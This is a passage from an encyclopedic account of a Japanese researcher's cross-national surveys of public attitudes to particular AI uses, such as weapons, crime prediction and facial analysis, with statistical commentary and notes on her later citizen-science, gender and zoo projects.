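Japanese respondents disagreed most with AI weapons, and American respondents with AI crime prediction. Hartwig and Ikkatai suggest that Japan's pacifist constitution and the history of American military intervention may explain the difference over weapons, but the survey did not ask people for their reasons.

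The paper describes the differences between the countries as not statistically significant, because they are all smaller than one standard deviation. But these are differences between averages, so they should be judged against the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average, and not the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so with more than 1,000 people in each country, it is over 30 times smaller.

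The paper's table of averages does not include standard deviations, but on a seven-point scale they can hardly exceed 3, which would require half the people to answer 1 and half to answer 7. With a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the difference between the countries would be 3 × √(1/1108 + 1/1063), or about 0.13, and any difference above about 0.25 would be significant at the usual 5% level. Of the 52 differences, 36 are larger than that, including all 13 for weapons. With a more realistic standard deviation of 1.5, a difference of about 0.13 would be significant. A difference of less than one standard deviation does show that answers in the two countries overlap a lot.

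Significant differences in answers can appear even when opinions are the same, though. If Japanese respondents tend to choose 4, the midpoint, when they have no strong view, their averages move towards 4. They will then look more negative than Americans wherever the American average is below 4, even if people in both countries think the same. This could explain some of the gap on shopping, but not the gaps on weapons and policy. Every Japanese average on weapons is above 4.5, and the Japanese average on the policy question is above 4 in all four scenarios, so a pull towards the midpoint would make Japanese respondents look less negative than they are.

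The authors warn against treating the results as general attitudes to AI. A person's answers on one scenario were predicted best by their other answers on that scenario, and much less well by their answers on the other three.

### Criticism of ELSI in Japan

Ethical, legal, and social implications (ELSI) have had a place in Japan's national science plans since 2006, according to *Achieving bottom-up ethical, legal, and societal implications and responsible research and innovation*, a paper on synthetic biology. Wright (2023) argues in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* that ELSI is the main method of AI ethics in Japanese policy and that it conceals a deeply conservative approach. In Wright's view, the government treats ethics as something to add after the engineers have done their work and as a way to reassure the public, which leaves existing problems, such as gender discrimination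 in the AI field, untouched.

Wright studied policy documents and interviewed three members of the committees that wrote Japan's AI principles. The article does not mention the surveys by Ikkatai and her colleagues, but some of its argument could still apply. The group wanted scientists to consider public concerns during development, earlier than in the practice Wright describes. But respondents could only react to research already under way, using questions the researchers had chosen. A developer could also use the scores to plan publicity without changing the technology.

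In an interview with Wright, a member of the government council that wrote Japan's 2019 AI principles recalled a debate about whether to rule out military AI, in line with the constitution's renunciation of war. The council dropped the idea so that other countries could agree to the principles. In the following year's surveys, Japanese respondents opposed the weapons scenario more than any other use of AI.

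### Opinion before chatbots

The surveys record attitudes in September 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most respondents had probably encountered AI mainly through recommendations, translation, voice assistants and the news. The public has since begun knowingly using AI tools on a large scale for the first time, according to *What does the public think about AI?*, GovAI's review of opinion research.

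In a more recent survey in Japan, *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, Tetsushi Tanibe (2026) found that more people saw advantages than disadvantages in AI development overall. The most common worry was about unforeseen risks. People who felt that AI was a familiar part of their lives were also more willing to accept the use of data to train it, which suggests that wider use could have softened some of the concerns of 2020.

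However, Tanibe asked about AI in general, while the 2020 surveys covered four particular uses, so the results do not show how opinion has changed. Repeating the original scenarios would be a better test, but the researchers would have to rewrite the AI quiz. The quiz included a question about what AI could do "as of today", and one of the options, presumably counted as wrong in 2020, was that it "develops software on its own".

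## Cross-national AI studies from Kanazawa, and the move to Tokyo University of Science, 2021 to 2026

In October 2021 Ikkatai became an associate professor at Kanazawa University. She worked in the Faculty of Human Sciences until March 2023 and then in the Faculty of Regional Development Studies. In 2026 she moved to Tokyo University of Science as a professor.

At Kanazawa she continued to survey attitudes to AI with Yokoyama, Hartwig and Takanashi. Their octagon survey had covered only Japan. When the University of Tokyo announced the results in early 2022, the group was already gathering data in several other countries. They hoped to create a universal scale that developers and regulators could use to measure how acceptable a particular use of AI is.

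### Four groups from three questions

The next comparison added Germany. In June 2021, when Ikkatai was still at Kavli IPMU, the group surveyed 1,075 people in Japan, 1,095 in the United States and 1,086 in Germany, all aged 20 to 69. Respondents read the four scenarios from 2020 and answered the three questions of the short ELSI score, on ethics, tradition and policy. The results appeared in *AI and Ethics* in September 2022.

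According to Kavli IPMU, the group wanted something shorter than the octagon that would also suit other technologies. The octagon's eight themes come from AI guidelines, so they may not fit a subject like gene editing.

Three answers to a scenario can serve as coordinates, which makes each reply a point on a three-dimensional chart. The researchers plotted the replies from all three countries and concluded that it was best to divide them into four groups:

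- people who are optimistic
- people who are negative
- people who see a problem with the law
- people who see no problem with the law

A single question about whether people like the technology could have identified the first two groups. The other two are distinguished by their answers on the law, which an average score would hide. For example, someone who answers 2 on ethics, 2 on tradition and 6 on policy, where 7 is the most negative answer, has the same average (3.3) as someone who answers 3, 4 and 3. But the first person likes the technology and thinks the laws are inadequate, while the second has no strong view on anything. New legislation might satisfy the first and make no difference to the second.

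Ikkatai said that AI researchers and developers could use the groups to see what worries the public about their work. She had divided the public in a similar way in her citizen science survey, by interest in science. The groups in both surveys are a convenience, because a computer can divide almost any set of answers into four groups, even if people on either side of a boundary barely differ. The four labels also have no obvious place for someone who is neutral on all three questions, which matters most in Japan, where respondents to the 2020 survey often chose the midpoint.

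Older people were more concerned overall, as in the earlier surveys, and people who understood AI better were more concerned about the law. The table shows which countries Kavli IPMU singled out for each kind of concern.

| Scenario | Ethical | Social | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Germany, US | Germany, US | – |
| Shopping | Germany | – | Japan |
| Weapons | Germany, Japan | Japan | Japan |
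| Crime prediction | US | US | US |

The English version of the announcement is inconsistent about crime prediction. In the Asia Research News reprint, *Researchers develop a new way to see how people feel*, the opening line says the Japanese were more concerned about AI used to fight crime, but a later passage says the Americans were. The Japanese version names only the Americans, so the English opening line is probably wrong, and "crime" may have been written in place of "weapons".

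The American result is still surprising, because in 2020 the Japanese had answered all three short questions on crime prediction more negatively than the Americans. American opinion may have changed in the nine months between the surveys. In 2021 the researchers may also have adjusted for differences in age and knowledge of AI, which a simple comparison of averages does not do.

Ikkatai concluded that discussion of AI law and policy would become especially important. In the English announcement, she also said that countries differ in their "levels of understanding", which sounds as if some know more about AI than others. In the Japanese version, she said that countries differ in how they perceive the level of ethical, legal and social issues. Hartwig called the answers on the law the most distinctive result and said the pattern was clear in all three countries.

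However, someone could call the existing laws inadequate either because they want a ban or because they want clear rules so that companies can go ahead. The three questions cannot distinguish between these reasons.

A 2023 paper by Ikkatai, listed by Kanazawa University, uses AI Misora Hibari, the basis of the singer scenario, as a case study of how people experience the digital recreation of someone who has died. In July 2024 Shotaro Kinoshita, Ikkatai and Yokoyama published a way to measure, from the public's perspective, responsible research and innovation, in which researchers consider the social effects of their work and involve the public while they can still change it. Such a measure could apply to any field, so it continues the group's move away from scales made only for AI.

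### A second survey on weapons

Japanese respondents objected strongly to AI weapons in both 2020 and 2021. Hartwig and Ikkatai speculated that the country's pacifist constitution was a reason. Other researchers, in Denmark and Britain, later collected written comments in a study of the stories people know about AI in war.

For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed about 500 adults in each of France, India, Japan and the United States between December 2022 and January 2023. They asked about four storylines common in English-language fiction, such as machines that rise up against their makers and smarter weapons that protect them. They also let respondents say in their own words whether these stories missed anything important.

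Most of the Japanese replies that assessed AI weapons were negative, and only one was positive. Some people simply wrote that they were against war, an answer the researchers found only in Japan. One respondent mentioned the country's "Peace Constitution". These replies somewhat support Hartwig and Ikkatai's explanation, although a few written comments cannot show how many people had the constitution in mind.

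When asked what the stories missed, 43% of Japanese respondents said they did not know or were not sure. When asked whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons, 51% of Japanese respondents were unsure, while 57% of Indian and 51% of American respondents said yes. This uncertainty resembles the Japanese preference for the midpoint in the 2020 survey. But Bode and colleagues acknowledge that their questions required a lot of introspection, and few people can say how a film has affected their opinion of arms control.

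The evidence that the Japanese oppose AI weapons is stronger than the evidence that they differ from Americans on the issue. American comments in the same survey were also mostly negative, often because people feared that the technology would malfunction or reach the wrong users. Bode and colleagues also cite a 2020 poll by Ipsos, a market research company, in which 59.4% of Japanese respondents and 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In India, 56% supported them.

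In the ELSI survey, by contrast, the average American was close to neutral on the research and the average Japanese respondent was clearly against it. The scenario's favourable wording may explain some of the difference, if its arguments persuaded more Americans than Japanese. In that case, the survey measured how people in each country respond to those particular arguments for AI weapons rather than their general opinion.

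### Diversity awareness

In June 2024, *AI & Society* published a study by Ikkatai and seven colleagues on how attitudes to the use of AI relate to awareness of diversity. The study compared Japan, the United States, Germany and South Korea. The research team included everyone who had worked on the 2020 surveys, along with Yuko Itatsu, Jooeun Noh, Yujin Yaguchi and Kaori Hayashi.

The subject connects Ikkatai's work on AI with her work on gender. The best predictors in the 2020 ELSI survey were characteristics such as country and age, not personal values. Her gender surveys had already linked values, in the form of attitudes to gender roles, to people's views of academic subjects. Awareness of diversity could similarly be linked to opinions about AI, because people often criticize AI systems for treating some groups worse than others. As with the gender surveys, a link would not show which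 causes which.

South Korea is a useful comparison because it is another rich Asian country with different attitudes to technology. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* uses international polling to show that Japanese people have little confidence that AI will improve their lives or society. People in China are more optimistic, and South Koreans are too in some respects. Japanese respondents were slightly less pessimistic in 2025 than in 2022.

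### What AI may infer from a face

Ikkatai, Hartwig and Yokoyama also joined a larger study led by Chiara Ullstein of the Technical University of Munich and funded by the university. *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) reports what people in four countries thought software should be allowed to conclude from a photograph of a face. Unlike facial recognition software, which tries to identify a person, facial analysis software tries to infer what the person is like. Companies sell products that claim to detect a person's age, mood or even intelligence.

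The survey ran from December 2022 to March 2023 and had 4,468 participants: 1,123 in Argentina, 1,068 in Japan, 1,107 in Kenya and 1,170 in the United States. Participants read about a fictional company, ImageInsight, whose AI analyses portraits. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions. In one, the company uses the portraits to choose advertisements for social media users, and in the other it uses them to decide which job applicants to interview.

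Respondents then rated eight inferences on a seven-point scale, one at a time and in random order: age, gender, skin colour, wearing glasses, emotion expression, beauty, intelligence and trustworthiness. They explained each rating in one or two sentences. The 2020 surveys had not collected people's own reasons.

People in all four countries tended to reject AI inferences about intelligence and trustworthiness. They were more willing to accept that AI can in principle detect glasses, skin colour and emotional expressions. Views on whether it was reasonable to infer skin colour or beauty varied widely between countries. Japanese respondents were the most critical overall and Kenyans the most favourable.

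In every country, negative views were more common for hiring than for advertising. This is the study's firmest result. Each person read one of the two versions, chosen at random, so the difference must come from the use of the technology rather than from who answered. The result also supports the ELSI surveys' focus on particular uses of AI.

The comparison between countries is harder to interpret because the Japanese sample was much older. In Japan, 45% of respondents were 55 or older and 21% were under 35, while in Kenya 14% were 55 or older and 52% were under 35. The samples reflect the countries' real populations, but Ikkatai's earlier surveys had found that older people are more negative about AI, so age alone could produce a difference between the countries. For example, if 40% of people under 35, 50% of those aged 35 to 54 and 60% of those 55 or older objected to an inference in both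 countries, the overall figures would be about 52% in Japan and 46% in Kenya.

Translation may also have affected the results. The English and Japanese questionnaires asked whether an inference was "justifiable", but the Spanish one used *razonable* (reasonable), which the researchers thought more natural in Argentina. A person can find an inference reasonable without thinking it justified. The researchers relied on earlier work in which the choice between such words had made no difference. They avoided explaining the results by national culture.

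All four samples came from online panels. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) also covers people who are offline, through telephone interviews in Japan, Germany and South Korea and face-to-face interviews in Argentina.

### Sorting 35,579 reasons

The respondents wrote 35,579 explanations, too many to classify by hand. Two researchers for each country first worked through samples of the answers, and the whole team then agreed on 12 kinds of reason over six months and four workshops. They used hand-classified answers to train language models in English, Spanish and Japanese, and translated answers between the languages so that each model could learn from all four countries. This reduced the risk of mistaking differences in how researchers classified the answers for differences between countries.

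A little over 43% of the answers were about whether a face contains the information at all. One person wrote that "IQ cannot be seen just through a scan". About 18% were about what AI can do, and 17% were about whether the information was relevant to the advertisement or the job.

These reasons suggest a gap in the octagon. None of its eight themes covers whether the technology can do what its makers claim, which was what people wrote about most often for facial analysis. This may be partly because they were asked whether an inference was justifiable, which prompts answers about evidence, whereas the octagon is framed around ethics from the start. Even so, a developer who used only the octagon could learn that people want more transparency but miss that they think the product cannot work.

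The percentages are approximate because the models made mistakes. The final system had an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. This score combines precision (*P*), the share of the system's labels that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of correct labels that it finds, using the formula 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The system accepted a label if any one of its three models gave it a probability of at least 50%, a rule that finds more of the right labels but lets in more wrong ones. This is accurate enough to identify the most common reasons, but small differences between countries could be errors.

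The findings are also relevant to the European Union's AI Act, which bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. Respondents often accepted that AI can detect an emotional expression, but this does not mean they disagree with the law. Someone may believe that software can recognise a smile and still not want an employer to use it to choose whom to interview.

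### Tokyo University of Science and current projects

Ikkatai's new department at Tokyo University of Science combines science communication with data science, mathematics and the natural sciences. It expects its graduates to become schoolteachers, journalists, officials and public relations staff, among other things. Most of its 17 academic staff specialise in education, mathematics or statistics, and Ikkatai is the only one who lists the sociology and history of science.

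AI is now a smaller part of her published work. Neither Kanazawa University's list of her papers, last updated in January 2026, nor her KAKEN record includes an AI ethics survey published after June 2024. Both lists have gaps, so later surveys may exist. KAKEN records only work connected to particular grants, and none of its 57 entries for Ikkatai is an AI ethics survey, which suggests that the surveys had other funding.

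She still studies AI through citizen science. Her current grant, for 2024 to 2026, funds a project on how AI redefines the roles of experts and citizens, and the social effects of that change. Software can already do some of the jobs that citizen science projects have given volunteers, such as classifying images and transcribing old documents. This could leave volunteers with little to do except host instruments, or free them to help choose the questions and interpret the results. KAKEN's keywords for the grants she has led include Germany, interviews and participant observation, so her methods now seem to go beyond questionnaires. The nine publications and talks that KAKEN credits to the current grant are mostly about citizen science in general or the Thundercloud Project, and none has AI in its title.

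Ikkatai has also continued to work with Yokoyama on gender. In 2024 they and their colleagues published papers on affirmative action in STEM and on high school teachers' unconscious bias when advising students about physics classes. She is also a member of Yokoyama's 2023 to 2026 project on the STEM equality paradox, in which women often make up a smaller share of STEM students in countries with greater gender equality. Japan does not fit this pattern because it ranks low among rich countries on gender equality but has few women in physics. A new project led by Kei Kano, from 2026 to 2028, aims to develop a more inclusive model of science and arts education.

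Ikkatai has also returned to the subject of animals, now by surveying people. In 2025, she and colleagues including Yumi Yamanashi of Kyoto City Zoo published a comparison of how British and Japanese zoo visitors think about animal welfare. She is also a member of two other projects led from the zoo, one on supporting the lives of its animals and the other on teaching materials about endangered species.
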